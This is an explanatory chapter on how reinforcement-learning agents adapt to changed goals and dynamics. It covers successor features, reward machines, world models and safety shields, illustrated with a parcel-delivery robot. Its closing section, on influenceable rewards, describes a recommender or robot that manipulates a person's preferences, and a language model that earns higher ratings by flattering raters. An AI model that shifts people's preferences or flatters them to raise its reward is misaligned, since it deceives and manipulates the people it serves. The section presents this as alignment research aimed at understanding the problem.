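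## Adapting to a changed goal

When only a parcel's destination changes, what the robot has learned about the tiles still applies. An ordinary action value $Q(s,a)$ makes this knowledge hard to reuse because it combines the chance of reaching a room with the reward for getting there. A robot trained to deliver to A gives the short route to B a value of 0, which doesn't show how likely the robot is to reach B by that route.

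### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two parts separate. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features of each transition:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$$

The vector $\phi$ describes what happened, and the weights $w$ give the worth of each feature. For the parcel robot, the two features are "delivered to A" and "delivered to B". Each equals 1 when the robot delivers a parcel to that room and 0 otherwise. If parcels belong in A, the weights are $(1,0)$.

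Putting this reward into the definition of the action value gives

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\phi_t^{\top}w + \gamma\phi_{t+1}^{\top}w + \dots\big] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\phi_{t+k}\Big]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation. This leaves $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$, the vector of successor features. Each entry is the expected discounted sum of one feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation with $\phi$ in place of the reward, so an agent can learn them with the usual methods.

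| Choice in the hall, dry floor | Successor features | Value if $w=(1,0)$ | Value if $w=(0,1)$ | Value if $w=(0.5,0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route to A | (0.770, 0) | 0.770 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Long route to A | (0.590, 0) | 0.590 | 0 | 0.295 |
| Short route to B | (0, 0.770) | 0 | 0.770 | 0.616 |
| Long route to B | (0, 0.590) | 0 | 0.590 | 0.472 |

When the goal moves from A to B, the weights change from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The robot multiplies them by the successor features it already has and finds that the short route to B is now best, without any new learning. The last column shows that it can also handle payments it has never met. (A wet floor would change the successor features themselves.)

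### Generalised policy improvement

Successor features belong to a particular policy. In the hall this makes no difference, because the robot has nothing left to decide once it has chosen a room and a route. In a longer task, the dot product gives the value of continuing with an *old* policy under the new reward, and that policy may be poor. Barreto and colleagues therefore store the successor features of several policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and choose

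$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

In generalised policy improvement, the agent evaluates all stored policies under the new weights in each state and takes the action with the highest value. The resulting policy is provably at least as good as the best stored one in every state. If the value estimates are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\epsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.9.

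The new policy can be better than all the old ones. Suppose both rooms pay 1 and the floor is safe. Half of the robot's trips start one step from A and four steps from B, and the other half start four steps from A and one step from B. A policy that always goes to A earns 0.9 from the nearer start and 0.656 from the farther one, an average of 0.778. A policy that always goes to B has the same average. Generalised policy improvement picks the nearer room each time and earns 0.9.

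It cannot find the way to a room that no stored policy visits. If parcels now go to C, every action has a value of 0 until the robot happens to be one step from C's door. A further theorem limits the loss compared with the best policy for the new weights:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j \|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $w_j$ are the weights for which the agent has already learned an optimal policy, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. If a robot has stored only the policy for A when the goal moves to B, the bound is 28, although no delivery is worth more than 1. The theorem is more useful as a rule for managing memory, under which the agent should learn and store a new policy only when the new weights are far from all the old ones.

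### Estimating the weights

An agent that nobody has told the new weights can estimate them by linear regression on recent rewards:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi_i^{\top} w\big)^2 = (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top} r$$

Each row of $\Phi$ contains the features of one transition, and $r$ lists the rewards. The regression requires no planning and has few unknowns. One delivery to each room is enough to find both of the parcel robot's weights, whereas estimating the risk of a fall to within 5 percentage points took about 100 crossings.

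The agent should forget old rewards quickly. If the window it uses to estimate reward weights contains ten rewarded deliveries to A and one unrewarded one, it estimates A's weight at 0.91 and keeps going there. It can use a short window for the weights and still learn the successor features from its whole record.

The data must also contain the relevant events. A trip that ends in a fall has the features $(0,0)$ and gives no information about the weights. If the robot has delivered only to A, the column for B contains only zeros, so the inverse in the formula does not exist and any weight for B fits the data equally well. After the goal moves, the first unrewarded delivery to A shows only that deliveries there are no longer rewarded. Unless the robot knows that deliveries to exactly one room are rewarded, it has to try B.

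Barreto and colleagues tested the whole method in a simulated building with four rooms, where the agent had to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. A new task began every 20,000 transitions, for 250 tasks in all, and gave each of the three classes of object a new random value between −1 and 1. Over 30 runs, the agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies without successor features. That method earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Agents that had to learn their features from the first 20 tasks also had this advantage.

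### When the features do not fit the reward

Suppose room A stops accepting heavy parcels, and half of all parcels are heavy. The feature "delivered to A" is the same for heavy and light parcels, so the regression gives it a weight of 0.5, and the robot keeps taking heavy parcels to A. Adding the feature "heavy parcel delivered to A" makes the reward linear again, with weights of 1 and −1. Any reward function is linear in *some* set of features, since the reward itself could be one of them, but in practice the agent needs to have the right features before the change.

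*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the guarantee to rewards that are not exactly linear in the features. The bound grows by $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gap between the true reward and its linear approximation. In the example that adds 10, again far more than any delivery is worth, but a small misfit still causes only a limited loss. The paper also removes the need to design features by hand by using the reward functions of past tasks as features. Each successor feature then becomes the ordinary value of one policy under one past reward, and the agent can represent any new reward that is a weighted sum of old ones.

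Other goals combine by logic. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, solve tasks such as "a room that satisfies both conditions" without further learning. Suppose one task accepts rooms A and B, and another accepts B and C. A robot standing beside A cannot find their common goal from ordinary values, because its value for the first task reflects only the nearest acceptable room. The method therefore learns a value $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ for every possible goal $g$, with a heavy penalty for finishing anywhere else. The combinations are then simple:

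- "Either task" takes the larger of the two values.
- "Both tasks" takes the smaller.
- "Not this task" subtracts its value from the sum of the values for the task that accepts every goal and the task that accepts none.

With four rooms, two well-chosen base tasks are enough to express all 16 sets of acceptable rooms. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that rewards differ between tasks only at the goals. In experiments where these assumptions did not hold, the policies were still optimal or very close to it.

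### Pretraining for rewards not yet known

Successor features require someone to choose features and practice tasks. Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn their own features and a whole family of policies from recorded transitions without rewards. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, explain them through the successor measure $M^{\pi}(x_0,x)$, where $x$ stands for a state and an action together. It is the expected discounted number of visits to $x$ after starting with $x_0$ and following $\pi$. Multiplying these visits by their rewards and adding up gives the action value. A full table of visits would be enormous, so FB approximates it with two networks:

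$$M^{\pi_z}(x_0,x) \approx d(x)\; F(x_0,z)^{\top} B(x)$$

Here $d(x)$ is the share of the data at $x$, and the vector $z$ selects a policy. $B$ supplies the features and $F$ their successor features. During pretraining, the agent draws many values of $z$, fits $F$ and $B$ to the transitions, and trains each policy $\pi_z$ to choose the action with the highest $F(x,z)^{\top}z$. When a reward function arrives, the agent computes

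$$z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\big[B(x)\,r(x)\big]$$

and follows $\pi_z$. The parcel robot could thus deliver to room C although C had never been a goal, provided that its records included trips there. It would still need to know what the recorded transitions pay under the new reward.

If the approximation were exact for every $z$, the chosen policy would be optimal for any reward function. Real networks use vectors of limited length, and their results are far from perfect. Asadulaev and colleagues compared recent methods on ExORL, which contains recorded movements of simulated bodies exploring without a task, and on OGBench, whose tasks include navigating long mazes and moving cubes. The table shows the average score over 16 tasks for ExORL, where the maximum is 1,000, and the average success rate over eight tasks for OGBench.

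| Method | How it handles a new reward | ExORL | OGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | Computes $z$ from recorded data | 592.5 | 45% |
| HILP | Different pretrained features | 538.5 | – |
| TD-JEPA (2025) | Different pretrained features | 553.2 | – |
| ReLA (2025) | Adjusts $z$ through new trials, with a correction to the values | 585.8 | 39% |
| LoLA (2025) | Adjusts $z$ through new trials | 616.9 | 42% |
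| ZOL (2026) | Adjusts $z$ using recorded data | 627.2 | 47% |

States that are common in the data dominate FB's formula for $z$, even if the new reward depends on rare ones. ZOL, Asadulaev and colleagues' own method, uses $F$ and $B$ to estimate how often a policy would visit each recorded state relative to how often that state appears in the data. It estimates the policy's return from these ratios and adjusts $z$ to raise that estimate.

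Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. ZOL was best or joint best on only 6 of the 16 ExORL tasks. TD-JEPA's low average is due to the four maze tasks. On the other 12, it averaged 619 and ZOL averaged 605. On OGBench, ZOL's entire lead over FB comes from one puzzle, which ZOL solved 14 per cent of the time and FB never solved. No method succeeded more than 3 per cent of the time in a task with two cubes.

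Much simpler pretraining works about as well. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, learn features by predicting future states in compressed form. A penalty keeps the features from becoming too similar, which would narrow the range of rewards they can express. On a slightly different set of 16 ExORL tasks, their method, RLDP, averages 586, compared with 576 for FB, 580 for a third method, PSM, and 170 for features from an untrained network. The choice of method mattered more with recorded data that covered few situations, where RLDP beat its competitors on five of six tasks.

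FB is known to perform poorly when trained on narrow data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed all leftward movements from a maze dataset and asked for policies to reach two goals. FB overvalued the missing actions and reached neither goal, while a version that lowers the values of actions absent from the data reached both. Jeen also found that noisy observations can make FB misidentify the task.

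FB also covers only goals that are sums of rewards for individual steps. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent with one state and two actions that should use both equally often. FB may learn only policies that always take the same action in a given state, and none of those policies meets this goal. The paper's method adds an entropy bonus during pretraining so that the learned policies include random ones, then searches for the $z$ whose policy best meets the goal.

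### Rewards that depend on the stage of a task

Sometimes a reward only appears to change. Suppose the robot must scan each parcel before delivery, which takes one step in the hall, and delivering a parcel to room A earns 1 if it has been scanned and 0 otherwise. If the state contains only the robot's position and whether it is upright, delivery from the same state sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. An agent that learns from such data does not learn to scan, because scanning earns nothing itself and seems to use a step without changing the state. The agent therefore goes straight to A with an unscanned parcel and earns 0.

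Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a reward machine, a small automaton that records the stage of the task. The machine has a finite set of states $u$. A labelling function $L$ detects relevant events, such as "parcel scanned", and the machine moves accordingly. In the version that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) present in *Reward Machines*, each machine state has its own reward function:

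$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t,\, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t)(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscanned | Parcel scanned | Scanned | 0 |
| Unscanned | Handover at A | End | 0 |
| Scanned | Handover at A | End | 1 |

The reward is stationary over the pair $(s,u)$, so standard methods apply again. On a dry floor, the short route to A is worth 0.770 from (hall, scanned) and 0 from (hall, unscanned). Scanning first is worth $0.9 \times 0.770 = 0.693$, so the robot scans. The machine state is a kind of context, but the agent can observe it and changes it through its own actions.

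Knowing the machine also lets the agent learn more from each transition. When the robot hands over an unscanned parcel at A, it earns nothing, but it can calculate that a scanned parcel would have earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues add one such imagined transition to the data for every machine state, so the robot can learn the way to A before it has scanned a parcel. Q-learning on this data still converges to the best policy, given a table of values and enough exploration. If the destination changes to B, the robot can run its recorded events through the new machine and recompute every reward.

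Dividing the task into separately learned stages is less reliable. Suppose one scanner is one step away and six steps from A, and another is two steps away and three steps from A. A policy trained only to scan as soon as possible picks the nearer scanner, which takes seven steps in total and gives a value of 0.478 on a safe floor. Using the other scanner would take five steps and give 0.590.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. It can represent "a bonus after the tenth delivery", but not "a bonus whenever A and B have received equally many parcels" if the number of parcels is unbounded.

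### Known and learned reward machines

In all these examples, a programmer writes the machine and supplies a detector for each event. This is reasonable when someone has to program the reward anyway. Otherwise, the agent has to infer the stages from its records. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) lists work on this from 2019 onwards, including methods that learn the machine and the policy together and methods that handle partly random rewards.

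One approach is to look for the smallest reward machine that reproduces every recorded reward. If the robot received no reward for one delivery to A but was rewarded for a delivery after a scan, it can infer that the smallest such machine has two states. But if a corridor lamp turned green during every scan, a machine that responded to the lamp instead of the scan would fit the rewards equally well. The robot would discover the mistake only when one event happened without the other.

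A real change of goal is also harder for the robot to recognise when it has to learn the machine. If a scanned parcel suddenly brings no reward at A, the destination may have moved, or the task may have a further stage that the robot has not discovered. With a known machine, the robot can rule out a missing stage and immediately re-estimate the reward for each room.

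## Adapting to changed dynamics

Successor features handle a new destination well but fail when the floor becomes wet. Suppose the robot learned its successor features, the expected discounted deliveries to each room, while the tiles were dry. With the weights set for room A, they still give the short route a value of 0.770, so the robot takes it. On wet tiles that route is worth only 0.324, while the long route is worth 0.590. Re-estimating the reward weights does not help, because every parcel that reaches A still earns a reward of 1 and the regression returns the same weights.

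### Why stored values become invalid

An action value depends on the rewards and on the successor measure $M^{\pi}$, the expected discounted visits to each state. A new reward function leaves $M^{\pi}$ unchanged, so the agent can still use it, but new dynamics change it.

Because $M^{\pi}$ adds up visits over all future steps, one changed transition probability alters it for every state from which the policy might reach that transition. If the routes from forty starting points cross the same tiles, the successor features of all forty are wrong once the tiles are wet. In this simple case the robot could correct each of them by multiplying by 0.4/0.95. But a route that crosses the tiles twice would need the square of that factor, and a trained network does not store how often each route crosses them.

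A model that predicts one step at a time is easier to repair, because only its prediction for the tiles is wrong. However, the robot has to plan again with the corrected model.

Another solution is to learn successor features for each floor condition. In the notation of the factored model, the dynamics factor then enters the features and the reward factor enters the weights:

$$Q(s,a)=\psi(s,a,\theta^s)^{\top}w(\theta^r)$$

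A robot that has learned $\psi$ for both dry and wet tiles can handle any rewards on either floor if it can tell which floor it is on.

### Conditioning on inferred dynamics

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) shows that a forward-backward (FB) representation can fail when its reward-free training data come from several dynamics. The experiment used a grid where walls and doors moved between episodes. After training on a single layout, most of the vectors $z$ that select a policy led to the same, correct action from a given square. After training on a mixture of layouts, the vectors led to different actions, and the resulting policy suited none of the layouts. The paper calls this interference. As with the parcel robot's mixed buffer, it occurs because the model learns an average of futures that never occur together.

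Belief-FB adapts to changed dynamics with an encoder that reads a set of transitions from the current environment and produces a vector $h$, which becomes an extra input to the network for the successor features. The encoder learns by predicting next states, so it needs no dynamics labels. A second version, Rotation-FB, also changes the pretraining by drawing the policy vectors $z$ from directions near $h$ instead of from all directions, which keeps policies for different dynamics apart.

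The table gives scores under dynamics absent from training. Higher is better, and the scale for the ant differs from the others.

| Method | Rooms with new walls | New mazes | Ant in new winds | Objects with low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| FB with a label for each training environment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
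| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The version in the third row scored 0.90, 0.92, 780 and 0.95 on the training dynamics, but a label for a known environment contains no information about a new one. The vector $h$ describes the dynamics themselves. For the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the vectors lay on a circle in the order of the wind directions, including the four directions held out of training.

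Belief-FB needs a trajectory of random actions in the new environment, and it performed poorly when this was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps. The parcel robot might not cross the tiles even in 100 random steps, and $h$ would then contain no evidence that they are wet.

### Learning successor features at several speeds

An agent can also keep relearning its successor features as the dynamics drift. The danger is that each update overwrites what the network knew about earlier conditions. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, address this with a chain of copies of the successor-feature network. Only the first copy learns from experience. Each copy in the middle of the chain then moves towards its two neighbours:

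$$\psi_k \leftarrow \psi_k+\eta_k\big[g_{k-1,k}(\psi_{k-1}-\psi_k)+g_{k,k+1}(\psi_{k+1}-\psi_k)\big]$$

The step size $\eta_k$ and the couplings $g$ shrink along the chain, so later copies change more slowly. The first copy follows the current dynamics, and the slower copies pull it back towards the dynamics that held over a longer period.

In one test, the agent moved through four rooms with a slippery floor, where a random action replaced the chosen one with a probability that drifted over time. In others, the body mass of simulated walking and running robots drifted. Over five seeds, methods that preserved old knowledge did better than methods that reset parts of the network, and the chain of successor features did best overall. Chains with six or nine copies worked better than chains with three. When the mass varied by only a quarter of the largest amount tested, however, applying the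 chain to ordinary action values worked better than applying it to successor features.

These results seem to conflict with those of Iten and colleagues, whose agents benefited from periodic resets. The kind of drift probably explains the difference. The motors in Iten and colleagues' experiments weakened permanently, whereas the masses in Chua and colleagues' experiments rose and fell within a range, even in tests without a regular cycle, so old knowledge became useful again. Chua and colleagues' study therefore supports stability when the dynamics return to earlier conditions, but not for every gradual change.

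The chain adapts through training, so it responds slowly. If the tiles got wet overnight, the robot would keep falling until the first copy had learned from enough falls, while the slower copies pulled that copy back towards what they had learned on dry tiles.

### Correcting the actions when the possible changes are known

After some changes, the agent can still use what it knows if it corrects its commands. If a repair swaps left and right, the robot can swap its commands back, and everything it knows about tiles and doors applies again. *BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) generalises this to a known list of changes, where the agent has to find out which one currently applies.

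Each regime $z$ multiplies the commanded action by a known matrix $G_z$. The agent has a single policy $\pi_r$, trained under a reference regime $r$, and sends the command

$$a = G_z^{-1}G_r\,\pi_r(s)$$

The motors then receive $G_r\pi_r(s)$, as in the reference regime, so the movements and rewards are also the same, apart from noise. To identify $z$, five networks use two successive states to estimate the signal the motors received. The agent compares this estimate with the signal its command would have produced in each regime, and a filter accumulates the evidence.

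The main test used a simulated runner with six motors. Each of four regimes reversed three of them, and the regime changed every 250 steps. BAPR's return averaged 3,297 over ten seeds. Soft actor-critic scored 2,287 with the same amount of policy training, although BAPR also needed labelled data for its estimator. BAPR's policy scored 340 without the correction and 3,422 when given the true regime. BAPR identified the regime correctly 98.6 per cent of the time and typically took three steps to recognise a switch.

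BAPR nevertheless failed its preregistered overall test. One requirement was a higher return than soft actor-critic with at least eight of the ten seeds, and BAPR achieved this with seven. With the other three, even knowing the true regime would have given little or no advantage, so the main weakness was the reference policy, not the inference.

In a second experiment, with a two-jointed arm, soft actor-critic had the same regime estimator as BAPR. BAPR scored −6.8 to soft actor-critic's −14.4 and was ahead with all five seeds. Being able to undo a change evidently helped more than only identifying it, although BAPR's policy also had the easier task of learning under one regime.

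The method works only if a suitable command exists and lies within the motors' limits. If a worn motor delivers half of the commanded force, the agent can double its commands, but the motor's maximum force is still half of what it was. No command can make wet tiles grip like dry ones. Zhang and colleagues exclude unknown friction, mass and terrain from their claims.

### Planning with a frozen world model

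An agent with a world model can plan without stored values. It tries out many action sequences in the model, executes the beginning of the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and then plans again. If the estimated chance of a safe crossing in the parcel robot's model falls from 0.95 to 0.4, the next plan can use the long route.

The hard part is correcting the predictions. A model trained on many floors that receives only the current camera image will make predictions for the average floor. In three papers from November 2026, the model also receives recent transitions, and its weights stay frozen.

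#### A memory of earlier episodes

*LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini et al., 2026) stores every transition the agent has executed in its current world, across episodes. Each entry contains a few compressed images, the actions, the next image, and the error a model of the default world makes in predicting that image. A network condenses all the entries into a short code, which the predictor takes as an input. The agent updates the code before it makes each plan.

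The team trained the model on thousands of simulated worlds that differed in friction, delays, motor strength and other properties. They tested it on 82 conditions in three environments, with 150 episodes per condition. The table shows the percentage success rates for pushing a T-shaped block to a target.

| What the model uses | Changes within the training range | Beyond the range | New kinds of change | Combined changes |
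|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 56.3 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 32.0 |
| No memory, but weight updates during the test | 55.0 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 30.0 |
| Memory cleared after each episode | 67.9 | 59.8 | 75.2 | 42.0 |
| Memory from another world | 58.1 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Full memory | 86.3 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 53.2 |

A single earlier episode provided most of the gain. In four of the test worlds, remembering one episode reduced the error in the block's predicted final position from 31 pixels to 12, and remembering all 150 reduced it to 10. Transitions from a separate exploration phase worked about as well as the agent's own, so the agent does not have to collect the evidence itself. In one version of a task with a cube, however, memory lowered success under new kinds of change from 66.4 to 61.4 per cent.

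LeMémoire relies on the world staying the same while its memory grows. When Pinon and colleagues switched to another world every 25 episodes, the agent achieved 56.7 per cent with the full memory and 66.3 per cent with a memory of only the last 50 transitions. With the short memory, it took about nine episodes to recover from a switch. An agent with frozen weights therefore still needs to forget, but it can do so by deleting old transitions from its input, without retraining.

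#### Familiar changes in unfamiliar pairs

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models in a grid where hidden rules changed how a command moved the agent. The models trained on one rule at a time and were then tested on pairs of rules. They predicted the next state correctly in 31.6 per cent of cases without context, and in 69.3 per cent when given 256 transitions from random actions as context. The models had neither labels for the rules nor separate factors, so some recombination is possible with an undivided context.

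With a separate set of models, Yan and colleagues varied the context to find out which information mattered:

| Context | Correct predictions | Navigation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, actions reassigned among transitions | 40.2% | 7.4% |
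| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Transitions collected under the wrong rules were worse than none. Immediately after a change, all of an agent's recent transitions still come from the old dynamics. A detector that empties the context after a change could therefore help even before the agent collects any new transitions.

Larger training runs made the context more useful for prediction. From the smallest to the largest run, the accuracy gained from 256 transitions of context grew by 34.5 percentage points in this grid and by 75.7 in another with keys and doors. But the gain in navigation success in the first grid peaked at 45.9 points and then fell to 26.6 in the largest run. Over the same range, a finer measure of prediction error began to rise on unseen pairs but kept falling in training, which suggests the models were overfitting to single rules. Each amount of computation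 was tested with only one training run, so the location of the peak is uncertain.

#### Lasting changes and passing disturbances

If the dynamics change in the middle of a trip, the agent cannot wait for the next episode. But a model that reacts quickly may also mistake a bump from a passer-by for a new condition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, use two internal states that respond to prediction errors at different speeds. In simplified form, the fast state $F$ follows

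$$F_{t+1}=0.8\,F_t+0.2\,f(\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the latest prediction error and $f$ is a learned function. The effect of an error halves in about three steps. The slow state has no such decay and accumulates errors, giving less weight to noisy ones. A bump affects mainly the fast state and soon fades. A heavy parcel causes errors at every step, so the slow state builds up. While the agent plans, it gets no new observations. The fast correction then fades from the predictions, but the slow one lasts to the end of the plan. The model also shifts weight among three component networks according to their recent errors.

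ε-WM uses 64 recent transitions to predict the next 40 steps, or two seconds. On five simulated datasets with joint failures, new payloads and similar changes, its average error was 16 to 34 per cent lower than the best of ten other models. After a lasting change, its error fell by 59 per cent within four steps, compared with 49 per cent for the next-best models. Removing the fast correction mainly worsened predictions for the first step, while removing the slow one mainly worsened those for the fortieth. In the datasets that included disturbances, the slow state moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four before it, but no farther than usual after a passing disturbance. Better predictions also led to better control in the one task tested, a runner with failing joints, where ε-WM's average return was 93.1 and the next best was 79.3.

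Reaction times this short are possible only when almost every step reveals the change, as with a payload. A wet floor can be detected only on the tiles, and even there the robot often gets across. ε-WM also clears both states before processing each set of 64 transitions, so unlike LeMémoire it cannot accumulate evidence from many separate crossings.

### How much experience each method needs

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
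|---|---|---|
| Belief-FB and Rotation-FB | Data from many dynamics | A full episode of random actions |
| Fast and slow successor features | No special data | Continued training over many episodes |
| BAPR | The exact list of possible changes and labelled data | About 3 steps |
| LeMémoire | Data from thousands of worlds, grouped by world | About 1 episode with an empty memory, 9 after a switch |
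| *Scaling to Adapt* | Data on each hidden rule | Up to 256 random transitions |
| ε-WM | Recorded states from changing dynamics | A few steps |

BAPR is the obvious choice if someone can write down every possible change and its inverse. A world model with a memory fits the parcel robot's floor best, because the memory can store crossings from many trips and the robot can replan without relearning any values.

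### Safety while the agent adapts

Until the agent adapts, it acts on a wrong model, and nine trips over wet tiles would mean more than five falls on average. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adds a shield, a program that checks the policy's actions before the robot executes them. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed, pretrained networks. It fits the weights to recent transitions by least squares, so its predictions follow the dynamics without retraining.

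The shield also needs a function $\nu$ that is positive in safe states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum. At each step it works as follows:

1. If the robot is too far from danger to reach it in one step, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It scores each action by the predicted value of $\nu$ minus a margin, $2L\Gamma_t$. Here $L$ limits how quickly $\nu$ can change, and $\Gamma_t$ is a bound on the prediction error.
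4. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound $\Gamma_t$ so that only a chosen share $\delta$ of prediction errors exceed it. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2 per cent. When the dynamics change and the predictions get worse, the margin widens and the shield becomes more conservative.

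They prove that the long-run average share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. If that happened 5 per cent of the time, the limit would be 6.9 per cent. If a safe action were always available, it would be 2 per cent. The proof assumes that prediction errors stay within $\Gamma_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that the safety measure changes smoothly with the state.

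The guarantee is weakest just after the dynamics change, when the robot most needs it. At that point $\Gamma_t$ still reflects errors from the old dynamics, so the assumption about prediction errors may fail. The theorem also concerns an average over unlimited time, which a burst of twenty collisions after a single change would not affect.

The evidence for safety during adaptation is therefore experimental. Two simulated robots performed four tasks in which gravity, mass, friction and other properties varied from episode to episode, including values outside the training range. The researchers combined the shield with a training penalty for risky actions. Over three seeds, this gave a better balance of return and safety than six other methods, even though those methods received the true hidden properties. Episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute. No property changed during an episode,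 so the tests do not cover sudden changes within one.

The shield typically looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulate. If the parcel robot risks falling on the second step of the short route, a shield that looks one step ahead would let the robot walk onto the wet tiles, where it may have no safe action left. A shield that looks two steps ahead could stop the robot in the hall, but only if its predictions already account for the wet floor.

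## When the changing goal belongs to a person

Most context models assume that the agent's actions do not affect the context. For example, rain wets the floor or an operator changes the destination, and the robot adapts. But when the reward is what a person wants, the agent's actions may change it. A recommender system that shows someone one kind of video for a month can change which videos that person enjoys. The agent can then increase its reward either by serving the person's preference better or by shifting that preference towards something easier to serve.

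### Rewards that the agent can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with the dynamic-reward MDP. It has the usual states and actions, plus a set $\Theta$ of possible states of the person's mind. Each $\theta$ covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and comes with its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. The transitions are

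$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Because the action $a_t$ appears on the right, the agent's choices can alter the next $\theta$ as well as the next state.

A person's earlier and later reward functions may score the same transition differently. If no policy is optimal under every $\theta$ that can occur, the problem is "normatively ambiguous". Adding $\theta$ to the state, which worked for the floor, makes the problem stationary again but does not determine which reward function should count.

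Suppose a recipient wants parcels in room B. The tiles on the way to B are always wet, and those on the way to A are always dry. The best route to B is therefore the long one, which makes a trip worth 0.590, while a trip to A would be worth 0.770 to someone who wanted parcels there. After three trips to A, the recipient gets used to collecting parcels there and from then on values only deliveries to A. The table gives the total value of 20 trips, ignoring discounting between trips.

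| Policy | Scored by the preference of the moment | Scored by the first preference | Scored by the last preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Always A | 13.1 | 0 | 15.4 |

A robot that maximises reward as judged by the recipient's goal at the time of each trip gives up three useful deliveries to change that goal, then earns 0.18 more on each of the other 17. Changing the goal is worthwhile when there are 13 or more trips. An ordinary learning algorithm will find this policy if it explores enough, even if nobody programs the robot to manipulate people.

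In Carroll and colleagues' own example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one gives the system a reward of −100. But it also makes him a believer, so each further one gives +100. We cannot tell from the rewards alone that changing him this way is wrong. If the recipient had insisted on B only because of a false rumour about thefts from A, the same table could describe a robot that helpfully dispelled the rumour.

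### Eight objectives and what they encourage

The paper compares eight objectives. The last column shows which room each would choose in the parcel example with 20 trips.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Main weakness | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences of each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy | A |
| Final reward | By the preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier selves | A |
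| Initial reward | By the preferences at the start | Can lock them in | B |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences | B |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the agent must not alter how preferences develop | Often allows little beyond inaction | B |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step ahead | Less capable, and can still influence people | B |
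| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences declared correct | Someone has to choose that set | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self must rate it at least as high as inaction | Often allows only inaction | Either |

Under simplifying assumptions, several of these objectives resemble current practice. Training a recommender system on clicks resembles optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on human ratings resembles optimising final reward, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them, so the model can get higher ratings by flattering them.

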